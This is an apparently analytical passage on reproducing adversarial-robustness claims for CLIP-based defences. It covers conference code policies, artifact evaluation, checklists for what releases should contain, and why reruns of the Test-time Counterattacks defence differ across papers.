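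Li and colleagues report that this raises CLIP's average accuracy under a PGD attack from 0.0% to 39.7% on eight datasets. Average clean accuracy falls only from 57.4% to 57.1%. They used the ViT-B/32 model and a perturbation budget written as 4.0, which presumably means 4/255.

The defence leaves CLIP's public weights unchanged, so the main thing missing is its code. An outsider reimplementing the defence would have to match its border, random alterations, optimisation step and weighting, and any mismatch could lead to a dispute like the one over Sabre.

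Estimating how often VLM defences release code requires a fixed list of defences, rather than a single example, and a record of whether each had code, weights or only a promise on a stated date. The date matters because promised code may be released later and working links may break. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories from these conferences that have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more.

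### What the conferences ask of authors

Under a code policy introduced in 2019, NeurIPS expected but did not require code with accepted papers that presented experiments on a new algorithm (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*). Authors had until the deadline for the final version to provide it. The share of papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being.

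The later survey found code for only 38% of NeurIPS papers from 2021, compared with that 74.4%, but the gap may not reflect a real fall because the two studies measured different things. The NeurIPS programme relied largely on authors' reports. When authors said they had included code with their first submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in 71.5% of cases. The later survey counted a paper only if a link still led to code several years after publication.

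NeurIPS now asks authors about code in a checklist that they attach to the paper. The 2026 version appears at the end of *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new attack against image classifiers. NeurIPS asks whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer "No". Under the guidelines, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark.

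Authors must still offer a reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results. For a new algorithm, a clear description can be enough. For a new model, they can give access to it or explain how to build it. A defence paper can therefore comply with a written description alone, although the researchers who tested earlier defences found such descriptions incomplete.

A "Yes" can also refer to code that has not yet been released. Kouni and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question about open access and explained that they would provide a link to the code upon acceptance. A count based only on the "Yes" answers would therefore include code that readers could not yet download.

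The other conferences in the five-conference survey have similar rules. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV encourage authors to submit code and let reviewers decide whether to look at it. ICML says it considers whether code is available when selecting papers, but it also lets reviewers ignore supplementary material. VLDB, a database conference, requires code. The security conference ASIACCS asks for code, but in 2026 it accepted valid reasons for omitting it and had no process for evaluating the code it received.

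Reviewers often don't look at code even when it is available. In the 2019 NeurIPS survey, reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases and that they had looked at it in 2,255 of them (43%). They found it useful in 1,315. More recently, Hicsonmez and colleagues checked 74 submissions they had overseen at computer-vision conferences. Sixteen included some code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those sixteen mentioned the code, and both merely praised the effort. This is a small sample from the researchers' own experience, but it suggests that acceptance is not good evidence that someone has tried the code.

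Volunteers sometimes check results after publication. In a reproducibility challenge linked to NeurIPS 2019, participants signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for AI coding agents, describes an effort to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML.

### Artifact evaluation

Some conferences have a separate committee that examines a paper's artifact. This artifact evaluation began as a voluntary process at a software-engineering conference in 2011 and is now common at leading venues, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of security risks in research artifacts. Papers that pass receive badges. In 2023 the USENIX Security conference had three, one each for artifacts that were publicly available, that ran, and that reproduced the paper's results.

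Authors can usually decline artifact evaluation without penalty, and most venues conduct it after accepting the paper. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, consider both weaknesses. They also point out that a badge for working code doesn't show that the code produced the numbers in the paper.

Even a badge for reproduced results doesn't show that an adversarial defence is robust, because the committee may only have rerun the paper's own attack, however weak. The badge still helps anyone planning a stronger attack, because it means another team has already managed to run the defence.

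The evidence on whether committees help is mixed. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the availability of artifacts before and after the leading security conferences introduced committees in 2020. But only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee during the rest of the study period, so the overall comparison could easily have obscured an effect there.

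They also found that artifacts that had passed an evaluation ran more often than others. Keita and Homan overlook this when they cite the study as showing no significant improvement in availability or functionality. The higher rate doesn't prove that the committees improved the code, though, because authors with well-organised code may be more willing to volunteer for evaluation.

### Proposals to check results without all the code

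Hicsonmez and colleagues think mandatory code release is unlikely to win general support soon, so they propose checks that require less from authors. Authors would submit logs of their main experiments with each paper, and reviewers would compare the logs with the paper. The logs would include the dataset and model sizes, the training settings, how the loss changed during training and the final results.

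In a later stage of the proposal, authors would supply a file with the model's outputs and a short program that computes the reported figures from them, and one reviewer would run the program. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried this with five experienced reviewers. The check took about five minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. The conference would then publish a rating for the logs and for the calculation, and a reviewer would check that any link to code led to the expected software.

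For a defence paper, the output file could list the model's prediction for each test image with and without the attack. A reviewer could then recalculate robust accuracy and check whether it exceeded clean accuracy, a warning sign that reviewers of the Sabre paper missed. If the attacked images were included, the reviewer could also check that they stayed within the perturbation budget. None of this would show whether the attack was strong enough. Hicsonmez and colleagues also accept that dishonest authors could forge the files.

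Keita and Homan are mainly concerned about forgery. They want conferences to require nonrepudiable results, meaning that authors can't later alter or deny what their computation produced. Their tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside an experiment and records the code, printed output and hardware activity. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and sends it to an independent service, which signs it with a key the researchers never hold.

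If R is the true record, the service's signature is σ = Sign(Hash(R)). The aim is that for any false record R* and signature σ* that a cheating author might produce,

Pr[ Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R ] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature, and ε_hash is the chance of finding a different record with the same hash. Both are practically zero with the methods K-Veritas uses. The bound applies only to changes made after K-Veritas has recorded the run. It doesn't cover an author who tampers with the operating system so that the tool records false information, or one who does many runs without the tool and then records the best.

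K-Veritas stores a signed copy of the source files with each run, so a record from the original experiment could have settled whether Sabre's fourth release was the code behind the published results, which Carlini disputed. But K-Veritas would also have certified the output of the Sabre team's faulty attack as genuine. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a poorly designed experiment remains poor even when its numbers are authentic. They developed the tool, so they have an interest in the proposal. They expect a general requirement to take three to eight years.

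### Whether conferences should require release

The strongest practical objection is the time it would take reviewers. Olszewski and colleagues spent an estimated eight person-years on their 744 papers. At the same rate, the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would take about 57 person-years, and probably more if all of them came with code to run. Automated tools may reduce some of this work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) tests such tools against the labels Olszewski and colleagues assigned by hand, including whether the code ran.

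A conference can require authors to publish code without asking reviewers to run it. Someone only has to check that the repository exists and contains what the authors promised, and Hicsonmez and colleagues have already automated much of that check for thousands of papers. Interested outside researchers can do the slower work of attacking the defence later. This rule would make it easier for others to find weaknesses in a defence after publication, though it would not stop a conference from accepting a weak one.

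Licences and confidential data are a more serious obstacle for some papers. Pineau and colleagues mention health care and finance as fields where authors may be unable to share a dataset, and suggest that they add results on a public one. This problem should arise less often for VLM defences, many of which already use public test sets and start from public CLIP weights. Where it does arise, authors can often release the test code and the trained model under a restrictive licence and keep the training code private, which Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as a commonly accepted compromise for companies. This suits robustness claims fairly well, because outsiders can attack the defence even if they can't retrain it.

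Company secrecy also seems to prevent code release less often than one might expect. At NeurIPS 2019, many industry authors left code out of their first submission, but most reported providing it by the final version. Their papers had a higher acceptance rate than those from universities, so the conference's voluntary code policy doesn't appear to have shut them out. A strict rule, however, might lead some companies to publish elsewhere or not at all.

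Accepting papers without code can also put other researchers at a disadvantage. Reviewers often expect a new method to beat the best published result. If that result comes from a defence that nobody else can run, another defence that was evaluated more honestly may look like a failure. Hicsonmez and colleagues call such papers "toxic" and know researchers who refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. They prefer to give more prominence to results that others can check.

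The case for requiring code release is stronger for papers that claim white-box robustness than for machine learning papers in general, because outsiders can't properly test such a claim without the test code and any new weights. A conference could require both by publication, with exceptions for stated legal or security reasons. NeurIPS already lets reviewers reject a paper for missing code when the code is central to its contribution, and could apply that rule to defences as well as benchmarks.

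## What a release must contain and how to get it running

Outsiders checking a robustness figure have to guess whatever the release leaves out. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock et al. (2024) repeat an earlier list of seven things to publish with machine-learning research: the hypothesis, the prediction method, the source code, the hardware, the software dependencies, the experimental setup and the code for the experiments. They write that current research rarely provides all seven. Robustness claims need a longer list because the attack is itself an experiment.

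### What each piece makes it possible to check

Without the defence code, outsiders can only test their own version of the defence. For a fine-tuned model, they also need the exact checkpoint that the paper tested. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on a million captioned images from the web, a method they called AdvFLYP. The model card, *AdvFLYP* (2026), provides two checkpoints and a hash for each, so users can check that they downloaded the right file.

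Even the right checkpoint file can load incorrectly. AdvFLYP's program starts from the original CLIP and overwrites only the weights that the checkpoint contains. It uses a PyTorch setting, strict=False, that ignores any weights whose names don't match the model. A partial checkpoint won't load without this setting, but if none of the names matched, the program would test the undefended CLIP without reporting an error. PyTorch returns a list of the unmatched names, and printing it would reveal the problem. FARE's loading instructions don't use the setting, so a mismatch stops the program.

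The attack code is hard to replace with a description. *Robust CLIP* uses a series of attacks on chat models. The first ones run APGD for 100 iterations in half precision (16-bit numbers), using several correct captions or answers in turn as the label. Images whose score falls below a threshold drop out after each attack, and a slower, stronger attack in single precision (32-bit numbers) targets the rest. An outsider needs every threshold and the order of the attacks to rebuild the series.

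The evaluation script shows which images counted towards the result. Hicsonmez and colleagues have seen experiments that left out difficult samples, and readers can't detect this from the percentage in a paper.

A list of test images matters most when the researchers used only a sample. *Robust CLIP* attacked 500 randomly chosen images for each chat-model task but measured clean performance on all available images. If about 30% of answers survive the attack, a random sample of 500 has a standard error of roughly

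√(0.3 × 0.7 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA with TeCoA beats LLaVA with FARE by 31.7 to 30.5 at 4/255. An outsider who tested the two models on different samples could easily find the opposite order. The difference in samples may also explain why LLaVA with FARE scored slightly higher on attacked photographs than on clean ones in the transfer test described earlier.

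Outsiders also need the prompt templates and class names, because these differ between papers. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (2026) combines each class name with a set of templates and averages the embeddings, while the counterattack defence of Xing and colleagues uses one template per name, usually "a photo of [CLASS]". The template can also change between datasets. For ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, the supplement to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives a prompt that begins "This is an artistic rendering of".

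A record of software versions lets others rebuild the environment. Without it, an update to the library that loads and resizes images could change the model's input without causing an error.

Setting a random seed makes a program's random choices repeatable. The counterattack defence uses random noise to decide whether to counterattack an image, so an image near the threshold may be counterattacked in one run but not in another. The code for this defence, *CLIP-Test-time-Counterattacks* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), sets the seed to 1 and the batch size to 256. Both settings matter because changing the batch size gives each image different random numbers, even with the same seed. Some randomness also comes from the hardware, so a seed doesn't guarantee identical results on another machine.

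Logs show how training went and what the evaluation printed. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, logs don't fully rule out leaked test data or "lookup cheating", in which a program recovers the right answers from the samples' identifiers.

The adversarial images are the most useful part of a release for finding the source of a disagreement. An outsider can use them to check the perturbation budget and can also run them through the defence once. If the predictions match the paper's, the model is working as it did in the original experiments, and any remaining difference must come from the attack. If they don't match, the fault is probably in the model, its weights or the preprocessing. A thousand 224-by-224-pixel images take up only about 150 megabytes uncompressed.

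### Three levels of checking and their costs

The quickest check is to recompute the metric from saved predictions, which took reviewers between five minutes and an hour in the trial described earlier. It detects only mistakes in counting and copying.

Re-attacking a released checkpoint takes more compute and tests the claim itself. The compute needed depends mainly on the number of attack iterations and the size of the model. According to the estimate in FARE's instructions, an attack of 10,000 iterations on LLaVA takes about two hours per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, 150 such attacks would take 300 hours. A ten-step attack on CLIP alone needs a thousandth of the iterations, and each one takes less compute because no language model has to run.

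Retraining the defence shows whether the method works or one checkpoint was good by chance. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention researchers who pick the best of several training runs, a practice that could explain results nobody else can obtain.

With adversarial training, each image needs about k + 1 passes through the model, k for the attack and one for the training step. FARE's released command runs 20,000 steps with 128 images each, or 2.56 million images, and attacks each with ten PGD steps. CLIP's original training used 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion. The cost of FARE relative to CLIP is therefore about

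(2.56 million × 11) / 12.8 billion ≈ 0.2%

which agrees with the estimate in *Robust CLIP*.

Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training from scratch often adds five to ten times more computation to CLIP training, which is already computationally intensive. At those rates, repeating CLIP's original training adversarially would take at least 2,500 times as much computation as FARE. They save some of this computation in training their own model, ΔCLIP, by starting with small images and few attack steps.

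| Defence | Training data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA and FARE | ImageNet, about 1.28 million images | Two passes, ten PGD steps per image |
| AdvFLYP | 1 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M | Fine-tuning of a smaller CLIP, ViT-B/32 |
| ΔCLIP | DataComp-1B, with original and synthetic captions in equal parts | From scratch in three stages, with two, three and then four PGD steps |
| Test-time Counterattacks | None | None |

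AdvFLYP uses web data, but its training set is slightly smaller than ImageNet, so its cost is closer to FARE's than to ΔCLIP's.

Researchers can get ImageNet if they accept its terms of use. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions, and Xing, Wang and colleagues drew their million pairs from the addresses that still worked. A new sample will contain different images, and some images in the original sample may later disappear, so their own list matters. According to the model card, their repository provides the data. DataComp-1B also comes from the web and is too large for most outside teams to use. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat CLIP's original training exactly, because its data is not public.

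A release may lack training code even when the data is available. The README in Wang and colleagues' repository lists code for evaluating their models and for training their version of LLaVA, but no folder for pre-training ΔCLIP.

### Resizing, normalising and saving the image

CLIP doesn't receive the image file as it is. A program first resizes the image, usually to 224 by 224 pixels, and normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour value and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. An attack has to take both steps into account. The counterattack repository does so by adding the perturbation δ to the image first:

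CLIP's input = (resize(x + δ) − μ) / σ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The gradient passes back through the normalisation and the resizing to the original pixels. If a program resized the images with a library that PyTorch can't differentiate through, the attacker would have to rewrite that step or approximate it.

Applying the budget after normalisation would make the attack much weaker. CLIP's standard deviations are between 0.26 and 0.28, so a limit of 1/255 on the normalised values would let each original colour value change by only about 0.27/255, even though the reported budget would be 1/255.

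Two papers can report the same budget, such as ε = 1/255, but allow different attacks if one applies the perturbation before resizing the image and the other applies it afterwards. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker who alters it at that size controls 3,072 colour values, while one who alters the enlarged version controls 150,528. The enlargement in the counterattack code also gives some neighbouring pixels a negative weight, so a change within the budget before resizing can exceed it afterwards.

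Saving the attacked image can undo part of the attack. Attacks compute with decimal numbers, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so rounding can move a value by up to half a level. With a budget of 1/255, that is half the change the attacker is allowed. The attack in the counterattack repository is less exposed than most because it moves in steps of a full level, and a value that reaches the edge of the budget then stays on whole levels. Smaller steps leave more values between levels. If someone applied the same budget after normalisation, every change would be under half a level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly.

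To avoid this problem, authors can save the images, load them again and measure accuracy on the loaded copies. They should use a lossless format such as PNG, since JPEG compression alters pixels too. The counterattack repository's `reverse_clip_img_preprocessing` function, which seems meant for this purpose, undoes only the normalisation, so the image stays at CLIP's input size instead of returning to its original size.

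### Comparing the code with the paper

Hicsonmez and colleagues say that differences between a paper and its code are not uncommon. Some details appear only in the code, and the public code omits some of the processing behind the published results. In their experience with image segmentation, researchers sometimes raise a score by combining several models or averaging over altered copies of each image, and barely mention it.

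A reader can look for such differences by listing every setting in the paper and finding its value in the released command. Any setting the command omits must come from a default in the program. The paper on the counterattack defence lists a budget of 4/255, two steps, a threshold of 0.2 and a weighting factor β of 2, and the command sets the same four values. Neither the list nor the command gives the size of a counterattack step. If a later version of the code changed that default, the same command would run a different defence.

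Some details in a paper are ambiguous until the reader sees the code. The counterattack defence averages the perturbations from its successive steps, with weights that grow by a factor of e^β each time. The formula includes the initial noise, but the pseudocode never stores it for the average. With two steps and β = 2, the noise would have a weight of only 1.6%, compared with 11.7% and 86.7% for the two steps, so including it would make little difference. It could matter more whether each step adds the gradient itself, as in the pseudocode, or only its sign, as in the repository's attack functions, which moves every pixel value by a full step. A reader with only the paper would have to guess which one the counterattack uses.

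The settings may also change between experiments. The released command is for attacks at 1/255, and the README has no separate command for attacks at 4/255. Against these stronger attacks, Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps from two to five, which left average clean accuracy 5.52 points below that of the original CLIP. A user doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be, so a fair comparison pairs each robust accuracy with the clean accuracy at the same number of steps.

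Reading the attack functions line by line can turn up other surprises. In the counterattack repository:

- The PGD function accepts a number of restarts but never uses it. Someone who asks for ten restarts, to make the attack stronger, gets the same single run.
- The default budget is zero. A caller who forgets to set it gets the original images back, and the model appears as accurate under attack as without one.
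- The function works on pixel values from 0 to 1, while the command gives budgets in levels. Passing a budget of 1 straight to the function would let the attacker turn black pixels white.
- The AutoAttack function requests the standard version, which has four attacks, and then replaces the list with two by default.
- The constants for normalisation have names that begin with "CIFAR100", but their values are CLIP's. Someone who "corrected" them to match the name would damage the classifier.

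None of these shows that the published results are wrong, because the main program may pass the right values. But they can cause errors for people who reuse the functions to build their own attack. Some differences between formula and code are harmless. For example, one attack function measures squared distance where the paper's formula uses plain distance, but squaring doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so the attack takes the same steps.

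Checking by hand is slow, and Hicsonmez and colleagues expect language models to take over part of it. They cite Paper2Code, a system that performs close to human level at rating how well a repository matches its paper. They still want a person to interpret the resulting reports.

### Why released code fails to run

Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures in the attempt, described earlier, to run 211 image defences. Semmelrock and colleagues add that shared code is often incomplete or only a skeleton of the full program, and that hardware differences can prevent a successful rerun.

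Small mistakes in the instructions can also stop a newcomer. FARE's README shows how to load the model directly from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The example imports one function from the open_clip library but then calls it through the library's name, which gives an error in a fresh Python session. Adding "import open_clip" fixes the error.

The counterattack code needs an Nvidia GPU. One file switches to the CPU if there isn't one, but the PGD function always uses the GPU and would fail without it. The repository's shell script first tries to activate the right software environment. On some machines that step fails inside a script, and the script continues in whatever environment is active. It is safer to activate the environment by hand and then type the command that runs the code.

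Data can cause delays too. According to the README, the program downloads most but not all of its datasets automatically, so the user has to find the rest. The repository also has its own versions of CLIP's source files and several dataset loaders, and replacing them with the standard ones may change the results.

Before a full evaluation, an outsider can save time by classifying a single clean image, then measuring clean accuracy on a few hundred. If clean accuracy is wrong, the cause is probably the weights, templates or preprocessing, and there is no point in running an attack yet. The next test is to attack the undefended CLIP, which should lose nearly all its accuracy.

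### Two repositories compared with the list

The table compares FARE's README, as it stood in late 2026, with a copy of the counterattack repository stored on 6 June 2025.

| Piece | FARE | Test-time Counterattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defence code | Training code for FARE and TeCoA | Main program for the defence |
| Checkpoint | Four fine-tuned image encoders, no hashes given | Original CLIP, plus fine-tuned models on Google Drive, no hashes given |
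| Attack code | Attacks on CLIP, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA | PGD, CW (another gradient attack) and part of AutoAttack |
| Evaluation script | Separate commands for classification, captions, questions and targeted attacks | One command for the main results, with an option for fine-tuned models |
| Software versions | Requirements file, tested with Python 3.11 | Environment file and requirements file |
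| Test-image list | None mentioned | None |
| Templates and class names | Template setting in the training commands | Class-name files for ImageNet and TinyImageNet |
| Random seed | None in the listed commands | 1 |
| Logs | None mentioned | None |
| Adversarial images | None mentioned | None |

Both releases contain what an outsider needs to re-attack the defence, which is the most useful of the three checks. FARE also provides the commands for retraining. Neither release appears to include saved predictions, so the check that needs the least compute isn't possible until someone has run the one that needs more. FARE's README has no command for the test with 40 harmful prompts, although the paper reports results for it.

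The missing files would have been easy to add, since the authors must have had the predictions and attacked images during the evaluation. An inspection also needs a date, because a repository can change. On 7 March 2025 the counterattack repository's README contained a request to wait for instructions, and by 10 March it contained the instructions.

### A checklist for authors

- Publish the defence, attack and evaluation code together, with one command for each main result.
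- Give a hash for every checkpoint, and make the program report any weights it failed to load.
- List exact software versions, the GPU model and the approximate running time.
- Name the test images by file or index, and include the class names and prompt templates.
- State whether the budget applies before or after resizing, and in what units.
- Set every value in the command, including the step size, batch size and seed, even if it matches the default.
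- Save the model's prediction for each clean and attacked image, with the logs.
- Save the attacked images in a lossless format, and confirm the result on the saved copies.
- Ask someone outside the project to follow the instructions on a new machine before publication.

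## Reproducing the number in the paper

Once the released code runs, an outsider can repeat the paper's evaluation with the attack unchanged and compare the result with the published figure. For a test-time defence, the attacker is usually oblivious, meaning they know CLIP's weights but compute the attack as if the defence weren't there.

Test-time Counterattacks (TTC), a defence by Xing and colleagues, perturbs an image a second time to undo an attack. It is a good example because at least three later papers report new runs of it. One paper's scores are close to the originals, and another's are less than half as high.

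### How TTC works

TTC first adds random noise n to the image x, with each colour value drawn evenly from −4/255 to 4/255. It then measures how far CLIP's embedding φ moves, relative to its length:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and CLIP classifies the noisy version. If τ is below 0.2, TTC treats the image as attacked and looks for the change δ that moves the embedding furthest:

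max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

The defence approximates this maximum with N steps of PGD, starting from the noise. It then averages the perturbations from each step, giving later ones more weight, and CLIP classifies the image with this average added. Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255.

TTC's objective needs no label, but it only pushes the embedding away from where the attacker left it and doesn't specify where it should go. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, see this as TTC's main weakness, because the attacker maximises classification loss while the defender maximises distance. Their defence, DOC, adds random sideways movement to each step so the search covers more directions.

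The rule for when to intervene relies on what Xing and colleagues call false stability, meaning that small noise moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean one's. They argue that small noise n moves the embedding by roughly ‖J·n‖, where J is the matrix of the embedding's gradients. An attack follows the few directions that most affect the classification loss, and random noise hardly points in those directions. This argument doesn't prove the rule, since a strong response in one direction doesn't imply a weak response in all the others. Their measurements of 100 images from each dataset are better evidence, and showed the effect for small noise and the reverse for large noise.

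Jiang and colleagues write that attacked images tend to move more under noise, and they attribute this claim to the TTC paper among others. But their own formula, like TTC, gives the counterattack more weight when the movement is small. A reader who rebuilt either defence from that claim would counterattack the wrong images.

TTC's results also depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, its average robust accuracy at 1/255 is 18.1%. This rises to 39.2% at 0.2 and 44.5% at 0.4, while clean accuracy falls from 61.5% to 59.8% and then 47.8%. Even images that TTC does not otherwise change keep the noise. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, that noise happens to raise clean accuracy from 42.6% to 53.2%, which makes TTC's average loss of clean accuracy look smaller.

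### TTC's scores in four papers

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, tested TTC against their own defence, MAC, which counterattacks several altered views of an image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, compared TTC with BaP, which edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a recognisable signal. The table gives TTC's robust accuracy in percent under PGD. The last column is the average over the ten datasets that all four papers tested: the four shown, plus Flowers102, FGVC Aircraft, Stanford Cars, SUN397, Food101 and DTD.

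| Who ran TTC | Backbone | Budget | PGD steps | Image size | Oxford Pets | Caltech101 | ImageNet | EuroSAT | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 4/255 | 10 | 224 | 24.6 | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 4/255 | 10 | 224 | 25.9 | 35.9 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Kim and Um | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 100 | 224 | 11.2 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
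| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 1/255 | 10 | 224 | 57.9 | 65.8 | 38.4 | 12.2 | 38.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 10 | 224 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 24.6 | 13.9 | 26.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | 10 | 224 | 27.0 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 23.2 |

The TTC paper doesn't name its backbone. Kim and Um label it ViT-B/32 where they copy some of the paper's scores, and undefended CLIP has the same average clean accuracy, 61.51%, in the DOC and TTC papers. Both versions of the backbone take images of 224 by 224 pixels. None of the papers makes clear in its list of attack settings whether the attacker alters the image before or after resizing.

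Jiang and colleagues come closest to the original. They report an average of 21.2% over the sixteen datasets that appear in both papers, and Xing and colleagues report 20.6%. Nearly half of that gap comes from PCAM, the two-category tumour test, where the scores are 51.6% and 47.4%. On SUN397, TTC's clean and robust accuracy both match the original to two decimal places. That is unlikely in a new run of a randomised defence, so the row may have been copied from the original paper.

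Kim and Um's low scores have two likely causes. They attacked with 100 PGD steps where the original paper used ten, and they ran TTC with its default of two counterattack steps where the original used five. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet supports the second cause, because they measured 51.8%, which is much closer to TTC's 49.4% with two steps than to its 34.0% with five. Both differences should lower the robust score, but separating their effects would require another run.

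Using the defaults was reasonable, since Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attacker's budget is unknown. But the 6.6% comes from testing TTC under harder conditions, so it is not a failed reproduction of the 16.3%.

The settings don't explain why Wang and colleagues report lower average scores for TTC. Their ViT-B/32 run uses the same budget and number of attack steps as the original, and they say they kept each defence's original settings. Yet TTC averages 26.3% in their run and 38.7% in the original. Over all sixteen datasets, the averages are 30.9% and 39.2%. The gap on Oxford Pets is 27 points. A uniformly stronger attack can't be the whole cause, because their CIFAR-10 score is much higher than the original, at 43.3% against 28.8%.

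Part of the trouble starts before any attack. This table shows the clean accuracy of ViT-B/32 with no defence, in percent.

| Dataset | Xing and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Kim and Um | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 82.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| EuroSAT | 42.6 | 42.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Food101 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 77.3 | 80.4 |
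| ImageNet | 59.7 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 57.8 |

If these are the same public weights, the differences must come from the test images, the class names, the prompts or the preprocessing. The prompt template probably isn't the cause, because the TTC, MAC and BaP papers all give "a photo of" followed by the class name. The class names could still differ, and so could the test images for datasets with more than one common split.

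Even so, these differences are too small to explain the gap on Oxford Pets, where undefended CLIP scores 87.4% in one paper and 84.2% in the other. Wang and colleagues don't list the step size of their attack or say whether it starts from a random point, so those are the next things to check. The quickest test would be to run each team's copy of TTC on the other team's attacked images.

### Attack settings that move the score

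The budget has the most obvious effect. TTC's average over sixteen datasets falls from 39.2% at 1/255 to 20.6% at 4/255, even with more counterattack steps at the larger budget.

The number of attack steps can matter even after the undefended model's accuracy has fallen almost to zero. At 4/255, ten steps already reduce CLIP's accuracy to 0.1%, so the undefended score can't show whether an attack ran for ten steps or 100. The extra steps keep pushing the embedding away from the correct class, which may make the damage harder for a defence to undo. To check whether an attack has converged, an outsider should therefore increase the steps until the defended score stops falling.

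The step size and number of steps also have to fit the budget ε. After k steps of size α, a pixel value has moved by at most kα, so if kα is smaller than ε, the attack can't use the whole budget. Very large steps also use the budget poorly, because each value jumps from one edge of it to the other. Kim and Um set the step size to a quarter of the budget and started from a random point.

A restart repeats the attack from another random starting point, and the tester counts the attack as successful if any start works. If each start has a 10% chance of fooling the model on a given image, and the starts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real starts are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller.

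The loss function determines which wrong answers the attack pushes the model toward. CLIP normally multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, but the formulas in the TTC and BaP papers omit this factor. Suppose the correct text has a similarity of 0.30 and one wrong text has 0.20. The correct text is then only 1.1 times as probable without the factor, but about 22,000 times as probable with it. With the factor, a loss based on these probabilities concentrates on the nearest wrong texts. Outsiders have to check the code to see which version the attack used.

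That ratio also shows how half precision can weaken an attack. A ratio of 22,000 gives the correct text a probability of about 0.99995. Half-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a program that stores this probability in half precision rounds it to 1 and loses part of the gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it can use a tiny value but not one that has become zero. The attacks on LLaVA described earlier switch to single precision for the images that survive the first rounds.

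Changing the model or the defence's settings can matter as much as changing the attack. When Kim and Um raised TTC's counterattack budget from 4/255 to 16/255, its robust accuracy fell from 6.8% to 1.3% on ViT-B/32 but rose from 4.6% to 25.8% on ViT-L/14.

An attack's name isn't enough to identify it either. TTC's own paper reports 38.2% accuracy under CW, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, with ten steps and a budget of 1/255 per colour value. Jiang and colleagues report 20.6% for TTC under CW at 4/255. Kim and Um report 42.3%, far above the 6.8% they measured for TTC under PGD, but their version of CW runs for 500 steps and limits the total size of the change across the image, not the change to each value.

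### AutoAttack and results combined image by image

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is meant to remove many of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed default settings:

- APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- A targeted APGD that tries to turn the image into each of several wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
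- Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the other three.

The targeted attack uses the difference of logits ratio. For the correct class y, a target class t and the class scores sorted from highest to lowest as s₁, s₂ and so on, it maximises

−(s_y − s_t) / (s₁ − ½(s₃ + s₄))

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, which avoids the scaling problem above. But the formula needs at least four classes, and PCAM has two. Jiang and colleagues include PCAM in their AutoAttack average but don't explain in the main text what they ran on it.

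AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the model still classifies correctly, so it combines the results image by image. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, attack A alone leaves 500 correctly classified and attack B alone leaves 450, but only 380 survive both. The estimated robust accuracy is then 38%. The two totals aren't enough to calculate this figure, because anywhere from 0 to 450 images could have survived both attacks. A release therefore has to record the outcome for each image.

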